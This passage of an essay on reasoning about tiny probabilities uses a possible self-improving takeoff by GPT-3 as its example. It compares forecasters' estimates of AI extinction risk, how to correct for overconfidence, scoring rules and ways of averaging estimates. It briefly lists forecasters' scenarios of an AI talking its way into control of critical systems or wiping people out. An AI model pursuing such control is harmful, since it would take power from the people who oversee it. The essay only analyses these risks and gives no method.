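The third source of justified confidence is a mechanism that people have tested many times. Alexander supposes that mathematicians have examined 5,000 great theorems for an average of 200 years each without finding one false, which makes a million theorem-years. The formula 3/n gives an upper limit of about three in a million for the chance that a given theorem will be found false next year. His figures are only illustrative, but they show how someone could arrive at a probability like one in a million.

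Even here, the quality of the test limits how confident we can be. John D. Cook, in *probability a number is prime* (2010), asks whether to believe that a computer test of a 200-digit number has less than a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of error. The mathematics may support that figure, but a fault in the program or the machine is more likely. Repeating the test with a different program on a different machine would probably improve reliability more than reducing the calculated chance of error by another factor of 10⁵⁰.

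### Is GPT-3 a ticket or an untested argument?

The number of possible networks doesn't justify treating GPT-3 like a lottery ticket, because OpenAI did not draw it at random. Nearly every way of setting 175 billion parameters gives a network that can't write a sentence, let alone design a better network, so the chance of a takeoff from a random draw would be far below one in a billion. But training selects networks that predict text well, and we can't tell from this count what else such networks can do.

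People who expect disaster sometimes count possible outcomes to argue for a high probability instead. One reply in the 2023 LessWrong discussion *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities of extinction ...?* argues that because most possible arrangements of the atoms in the solar system have no value to people, someone who is completely unsure what AI will do to those atoms should expect the result to be worthless. Another commenter compares AI to an airliner that can control only its engine throttle and will probably crash. A third answers that a ship nobody can steer bobs about. Ignorance can lead to either extreme, depending on which outcomes a person counts and how they assume one is selected.

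The person who started the discussion thought that 10 to 90 per cent was about as confident as anyone should be in such a young field. That is much too cautious for GPT-3. It would mean at least a 10 per cent chance of takeoff for every new language model, and so at least an 88 per cent chance of one or more takeoffs in twenty independent cases. But the limit is reasonable for some of the questions the estimate depends on, such as whether research ability appears at a sharp threshold, because people disagreed about that in 2020 and still do.

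GPT-3 looks much more like the untested argument than the ticket, because we have neither millions of equal alternatives nor a long record of comparable machines. It also differs from the falling pencil, because the mechanism has been known since Good described it. The optimist's argument from what the model could and could not do is good enough to justify a low probability. But it was an argument in ordinary language about a new kind of system, and nobody in May 2020 had tested its central step by asking GPT-3 to do AI research.

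A quick check is to find one specific way the estimate could be wrong. Suppose there was a one in a thousand chance that a sharp threshold lay within easy reach of GPT-3, and the same chance that someone would then push it over the threshold in time and start a takeoff. Both figures are invented, and both sound fairly low. Multiplied, they give one in a million. Anyone who still says one in a billion must think at least one of these figures is much too high, and should be able to say which.

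### Correcting only once

People who have just learned about overconfidence may correct for it twice. With a 1 per cent chance of a flaw and a q of one in a thousand, the optimist's low estimate rises to about 10⁻⁵. If someone then halves the log-odds, it rises to 0.3 per cent. Correcting twice has made the optimist's estimate twenty times the pessimist's original one.

People can also miss a correction that is already in the estimate. The optimist might have raised the probabilities of the later steps after imagining that the earlier ones had succeeded, which took the low estimate from 10⁻⁹ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. If part of the 1 per cent chance of a flaw was there to cover the mistake of not doing this, that chance should now be smaller. A pessimist who refused, out of modesty, to go below 1 per cent for research ability has also allowed for overconfidence, and adding another allowance would count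 the modesty twice.

The following procedure avoids most of these errors:

1. Check whether the event is one of many exclusive alternatives that are about equally likely. If it is, divide 1 by the number of alternatives and make no correction.
2. Look for a long record of similar cases. If there is one, base the estimate on it and state how similar the cases are.
3. Otherwise, write out the argument and repair every mistake you can find, including later steps that ignore the success of earlier ones. Call the result p.
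4. Estimate e, the chance of a flaw you have not found. For an argument that no one else has checked, anything below 1 per cent needs a reason.
5. Name the most plausible flaws, redo the estimate as if each were real, and use the results to choose q.
6. Calculate (1 − e) × p + e × q. If the second term is much larger than the first, say so, because the answer then depends on q and hardly at all on the original argument.
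7. Use shrinkage only for a number that comes without an argument. Choose the starting point before looking at the result, and don't use shrinkage on top of step 6.
8. Apply the same correction to the event's rivals. If the probabilities of events that exclude one another add up to more than 1, go back and lower q or choose a different starting point.

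## Why estimates differ by orders of magnitude, and how to measure the gap

The optimist's one in a billion and the pessimist's 1.5 in ten thousand are invented. Nobody appears to have published a probability of GPT-3 starting a takeoff, although people on both sides wrote about the possibility at length. Published estimates for related events also differ by orders of magnitude.

### The nearest published estimates

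*Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* (Christiano, Ngo, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2021) records a discussion from autumn 2021 about what the history of inventions implies for AI. Christiano suggested asking more directly whether GPT-3 would foom if engineers spent five person-years preparing it. He thought it would, with "very little engineering effort", but much more slowly than humans, who he thought took a few hundred thousand years.

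That sounds like a probability close to 100 per cent, but for a very different event from reading A. Christiano said in the comments that he was imagining a prepared GPT-3 left for billions of years on a computer that never breaks down, using new training runs, huge searches and a lot of trial and error. He thought he was most likely to be wrong if the time needed rises very steeply for a model as weak as GPT-3. In another conversation that autumn, he agreed that GPT-3 would not foom even in a billion years, presumably because in that scenario nobody had prepared it.

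Yudkowsky could not tell which answer he or Christiano should give. He guessed that Christiano would say no because five person-years is such a small project, although Yudkowsky was the one who doubted that GPT-3 was on a smooth path to general AI. He added that five person-years would be plenty for engineers with a textbook from the future, but that they would learn from it to throw GPT-3 away.

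Christiano also guessed that a model twice the size would need only 25 or 50 per cent as much total compute to foom. Suppose GPT-3 would need a billion years to foom on a given machine, and we want a model that would need one year on the same machine. That model must be about a billion times larger than GPT-3 if the figure is 50 per cent, but only about 33,000 times larger if it is 25 per cent. Two people who disagree only about which end of Christiano's range is right would therefore differ by more than four orders of magnitude about the size required. Small disagreements about a rate often compound into large ones like this, though nothing suggests that his guess holds over so many doublings.

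In the forum discussion *What is the risk level below which you'd be OK with unpausing AI?*, one commenter guessed that GPT-5 had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction, and was willing to accept that much risk for each new GPT. This estimate is close to the pessimist's, but GPT-5 is far stronger than a GPT-3-scale model and could in principle help cause a catastrophe without improving itself.

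The best-documented estimates are about AI in general. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked AI experts and superforecasters for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give these results:

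| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | too close to zero to read from the graph | 0.38% | 1% |

The AI experts' median estimate is about eight times the superforecasters'. But the middle half of the AI experts' estimates spans a factor of 48, so knowing that somebody is an AI expert doesn't tell you much about their estimate.

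### Four measures of the same gap

The tournament's two medians make a useful comparison with the invented pair for GPT-3, because different measures disagree about which gap is larger.

| Measure | GPT-3 takeoff: 10⁻⁹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | AI extinction by 2100: 0.38% and 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.015 percentage points | 2.62 percentage points |
| Ratio | 150,000 | 8 |
| Distance in log-odds (base 10) | 5.2 | 0.9 |
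| Difference in expected deaths, if the event kills 8 billion people | 1.2 million | 210 million |

The difference between the tournament groups' estimates is about 175 times the difference between the GPT-3 optimist's and pessimist's. If we compare ratios instead, the optimist and pessimist are further apart, and the ratio between their estimates is about 19,000 times the ratio between the groups'. One could accurately describe the optimist and pessimist as agreeing to within a fiftieth of a percentage point or as differing by a factor of 150,000.

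The distance in log-odds measures how much evidence it would take to move one person to another's estimate. The optimist would need about 17 independent observations, each twice as probable if a takeoff is coming as if one isn't, to reach the pessimist's estimate. The superforecasters would need three of that strength to reach the AI experts' estimate. The distance in log-odds also stays the same whether people estimate the chance of a takeoff or the chance of no takeoff, but the ratio of their estimates changes. For the chance of no takeoff, the ratio between the optimist's and the pessimist's estimates is 1.00015, but the distance in log-odds is still 5.2.

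Expected loss is more useful to someone deciding whether to train the model. It depends on more than the probability, and the forum discussion about GPT-5 shows how easy it is to get the other inputs wrong. One reply called a risk of 800,000 expected deaths "wild". Another objected that this figure left out every disaster short of extinction. Its writer assumed that deaths from GPT-5 would follow the same statistical pattern as deaths in wars, where smaller disasters are much more common than larger ones, and got 67.6 million expected deaths from the same 1 in 10,000. But that calculation works only if GPT-5 is certain to kill at least 25.3 million people, and nothing of the kind happened after OpenAI released it in August 2025. The objection is sound, since a failed takeoff could still do harm, but including smaller disasters requires estimating how likely each one is.

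Even a large gap may not matter to the decision. Häggström (2025) compares the release of GPT-5 with a taxi ride in which the driver offers to jump an opening bridge, saving five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Somebody with forty years left to live, who values every minute equally, should accept a risk of at most about one in four million to save five minutes. Two passengers who put the risk at 1 per cent and at one in 100,000 can therefore both refuse without settling their disagreement. The gap between the two GPT-3 estimates does matter if the limit for each new model is 1 in 10,000, as the forum commenter proposed, because the optimist would approve the training run and the pessimist would narrowly reject it.

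### Past inventions or new physics?

Estimates differ partly because people mean different events, and partly because they give different weight to the history of technology. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, and Rohin Shah argued about the second point in *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, using a bomb as their example.

Bensinger imagines an alien telling someone in 1800 that people will one day use entirely new physics to build a bomb that can destroy a city, and asks how likely the first such bomb is to destroy the Earth as well. Shah would start with how often technologies in general have made a jump of that sort. If about one in twenty had, he would say 5 per cent, then adjust as he learned how the bomb works. Bensinger thinks the history of boats and buildings is almost irrelevant, because the bomb's power depends on physics. He compares this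 to being in a bookshop already, when it no longer matters that most shops don't sell books.

Shah also starts at about 5 per cent for AI, and he sees nothing in AI comparable to totally new physics. Bensinger answers that the ordinary record of inventions is the wrong comparison, because humans already took over the world once through general intelligence. His approach still doesn't give a high estimate for GPT-3. Someone who ignored base rates and looked only at what GPT-3 could do would see that it could barely write a working function. Carelessly applying a 5 per cent base rate for sudden jumps to every new model would give a much higher estimate.

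The base rate of big jumps in technology is itself uncertain. A commenter on the transcript looked at the history of 50 technologies and judged that 12 (24 per cent) plausibly had a big jump at some point. The list included aviation, radar and aluminium. Other readers disputed some of the cases. One pointed out that computing power per dollar kept improving at the usual rate when, in 1959, engineers invented the MOSFET, the type of transistor on the list. Another doubted that European printing owed anything to earlier Chinese methods.

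Excluding both cases lowers the rate only to 20 per cent. A much more serious objection is that the 24 per cent covers a field's whole history, while a forecast about AI concerns a particular point in it. If AI's history as a field lasts a hundred years and a jump is equally likely at any time, the chance of a jump in the two years or so from the start of GPT-3's training to the end of 2021 is about half a per cent. Even that is the chance of a big jump of any kind, and none of the 50 technologies went on to design its own successors.

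Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, worried about dropping base rates altogether. If he gave a sudden jump in AI a probability above 5 per cent because it depends on unknown facts about the physical world, he didn't see how to avoid giving 5 per cent to the grand promises of countless start-ups, which also depend on such facts. The investor Peter Thiel had backed many such companies, and Karnofsky didn't think any had come close to what it promised. This is a good reason to want specific evidence before going as high as 5 per cent, but a much weaker reason to go as low as one in a billion.

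### Gaps in estimates of volcanoes

Estimates of other risks also differ by orders of magnitude. In the GPT-5 discussion, the commenter cites Toby Ord's estimate that supervolcanoes have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. A reply puts the chance that they cause human extinction at 3.38 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year, or about 3.4 × 10⁻¹² in a century. These estimates differ by a factor of about 30 million, which is 200 times the ratio between the optimist's and the pessimist's estimates, even though volcanoes don't develop unexpected abilities as language models can.

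The two figures describe different events, because an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense includes a permanent collapse that leaves some people alive. The reply argues that even extinction need not be existential. If people died out in a disaster like the one that killed the dinosaurs, another intelligent species would have about a billion years to evolve. Assuming that this takes 132 million years on average, the chance that it never happens is e^(−1,000/132), or about 0.05 per cent. Counting only extinctions after which no intelligent species evolves therefore lowers the probability by a factor of about 2,000, even if the estimated risk of extinction from volcanoes is unchanged.

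The form of the question can add more orders of magnitude. A person who answers in whole percentages can't choose anything between 0 and 1. If they don't want to call a takeoff impossible, they'll write 1 per cent, which is ten million times the optimist's estimate. Asked for "one in how many?", the same person might write a million. Descriptive words can hide equally large differences. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she gave AI only a 15 per cent chance of causing doom. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that word for a figure about a thousand times lower, around 0.015 per cent, which is the pessimist's estimate for GPT-3.

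### Months of argument

The 2022 tournament lasted for months, and its organisers paid participants for persuading others. Yet the organisers reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active. This suggests that people don't differ mainly because some of them had missed an argument, since discussion should then have brought them closer.

The forecasters' written reasons help explain why their estimates differ so much. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the forecasters hardly used quantitative models, especially for what would happen after somebody built a powerful AI. Their scenarios included an AI that talks its way into control of critical systems, one that accidentally wipes people out by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, and, more hopefully, one that looks for resources in space and leaves the Earth alone. No experiment in 2022 could have shown whether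 a given scenario deserved a probability of 10 per cent or a thousandth of that.

The institute followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It traced many of the disagreements between a group worried about AI and a group of sceptics to general views of the world that go well beyond AI. Part of the gap was about timing, because the two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were close. The worried group put about 40 per cent on bad outcomes from AI over that period, and the sceptics about 30 per cent.

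### What a safe year is worth

Forecasters usually settle such disagreements by scoring each forecast against what happened. Under the logarithmic rule, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and worse ones score lower. If GPT-3 does not take off, the optimist scores −0.000000001 and the pessimist −0.00015, so the optimist wins by 0.00015. If it does take off, the optimist scores −20.7 and the pessimist −8.8, so the optimist loses by 11.9. GPT-3 provides only one trial, but it would take about 20,000 safe trials to reject the pessimist's figure at the usual 95 per cent level, and nearly 80,000 to make up for the optimist's loss from a single takeoff.

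Narayanan and Kapoor think that track records from other subjects can't help either. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who face events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability, and G does the same except that G never goes below 1 per cent. They estimate that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 per cent chance of a better logarithmic score than G, and about a trillion with the Brier score, which squares the distance between the forecast and the outcome.

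Let ε be G's lowest forecast, here 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on events whose true probability is below ε, which make up a fraction ε of all events. On those events, F's average advantage in logarithmic score is also roughly ε, so its average advantage over all events is about ε². Chance makes an average over N forecasts vary by about √(0.1/N). Detecting an advantage of ε² despite this variation requires N to be on the order of 1/ε⁴, which is 100 million.

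These numbers are so large because F and G forecast different sets of events, and one of them may get easier questions. If both forecast the same events, their scores are identical wherever the true probability is above 1 per cent, and most of the chance variation cancels. Among 100,000 shared events, about 1,000 have a true probability below 1 per cent. About five of those will happen, while G's forecasts imply ten. That difference is roughly enough to tell F and G apart, so the comparison needs only a thousandth of the original number of events.

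Larger overestimates are easier to detect. If someone assigns a 1 per cent probability to each of 300 independent events that are really one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. If 1 per cent were correct, there would be a 95 per cent chance of at least one. Scoring can therefore expose people who overestimate small risks, provided that they make hundreds of such forecasts and someone checks the outcomes. But there aren't hundreds of events similar to a takeoff. A person who is well calibrated about rare storms or side effects may still be very bad at judging language models, and Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument when they say that skill may not carry over to events so unlike the ones it was tested on.

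The tournament used reciprocal scoring to avoid a long wait for results. This method rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts, on the assumption that the best way to do this is to work out the truth. It did as well as ordinary scoring in a test on the effects of Covid policies. But the tournament's medians are now public, so later forecasters of takeoffs may score better by starting from those numbers than by working out the truth. Their estimates could then converge without anyone learning anything about AI.

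### Which average?

A reader who can't decide between the optimist and the pessimist may want to average them. The ordinary arithmetic mean is

(10⁻⁹ + 1.5 × 10⁻⁴) / 2 ≈ 7.5 × 10⁻⁵

The geometric mean multiplies the two estimates and takes the square root:

√(10⁻⁹ × 1.5 × 10⁻⁴) ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻⁷

The arithmetic mean is nearly 200 times the geometric mean. If a takeoff killed everyone, the expected loss would be 600,000 lives using the arithmetic mean and about 3,100 using the geometric mean. The arithmetic mean is about half the pessimist's estimate, and it would hardly change if the optimist said one in a trillion. The geometric mean is halfway between the two estimates on a logarithmic scale.

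Which mean to use depends on why the two people disagree. If only one of them has the right account of GPT-3, and a judge thinks each equally likely to be right, the judge's probability of takeoff should be the arithmetic mean of their estimates. If both are making rough measurements of the same quantity, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean is a better guess. Of the two corrections for overconfidence, allowing for a flawed argument uses a weighted arithmetic mean, and moving the log-odds halfway towards a starting point uses a geometric mean of the odds.

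A third estimate can distort the geometric mean if it is recklessly low, or the arithmetic mean if it is recklessly high. If the third person is as confident as Richard Carrier, who gave 10⁻²⁰ for the arrival of uncontrollable AI, the arithmetic mean falls only from 7.5 to 5 in 100,000, but the geometric mean drops to about one in 90 billion, far below the optimist's estimate. If the third person instead says 10 per cent, the geometric mean becomes 2.5 in 100,000, while the arithmetic mean jumps to 3.3 per cent.

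The same choice arises when one person is unsure which figure is right. Someone who gives the optimist's figure a 60 per cent chance and the pessimist's 40 per cent has a median of one in a billion and a mean of 6 in 100,000. People score best under the logarithmic rule, on average, by reporting the mean. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this inflates forecasts, because the median may be closer to what people intuitively call their true belief. But the mean is the right number for a decision. If the 60 and 40 per cent are justified, about six takeoffs will happen in 100,000 cases like this one, and a planner who used the median would expect almost none.

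For GPT-3 the arithmetic mean makes more sense, since the optimist and the pessimist disagree about what kind of thing GPT-3 was. Equal weights are harder to defend, so anyone using the mean still has to decide how far to believe each side. Giving the pessimist's account a 1 per cent chance of being right, instead of 50 per cent, lowers the estimate from 7.5 in 100,000 to 1.5 in a million. Averaging more people's estimates helps only if their mistakes differ, and forecasters who have read the same essays may well make the same mistakes.

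### Should anyone act on such numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They see three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability. An insurer can point to past accidents by similar drivers. An astronomer can estimate the danger from asteroids by combining thousands of observed small impacts with the physics of large ones. A forecaster without either kind of evidence can only ask for trust, and forecasts of AI risk have no record of success to justify it. The estimates are therefore guesses, and a government that limits what people may do must be able to give them reasons they could accept.

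Narayanan and Kapoor also think the guesses are probably too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, a high estimate can signal loyalty among people who work on AI safety, and many forecasters come from circles that already worry about human extinction. These reasons are plausible, but the same kind of selection can lower estimates elsewhere, because people who find the idea of a takeoff silly have little reason to study it. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons for underestimation because they think whoever wants to restrict others has to make the case. That may be a fair rule for politics, but it isn't evidence of whether an estimate is too high or too low.

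Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a wide range of risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader of the essay replied that the uncertainty applies in both directions, and asked why the policies shouldn't also have to do some good if the risk is high. The essay also says that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, but if nobody can estimate the danger, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident of that.

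Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is weaker for GPT-3, because it was a single model with a known design, and people could have tested the relevant ability for very little money. They accept that forecasts may help companies with private decisions, and the decision to train GPT-3 was one. They also ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence. A four-step estimate does this, although each step still contains a guess. They are right that we can't use a forecasting model to calculate the chance that the same model is wrong.

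Another reader raised a problem that better numbers wouldn't solve. To decide whether to prepare for asteroids, people need to know the risk if they do nothing. If astronomers were sure to deflect every dangerous asteroid, the chance of a fatal impact would be close to zero, but we would still need the astronomers. With AI, "doing nothing" is hard to define, since companies try to make their products controllable in any case. The optimist's estimate for GPT-3 includes a 90 per cent chance that somebody would stop the takeoff, so nobody can use it to argue that OpenAI had no need to watch the model.
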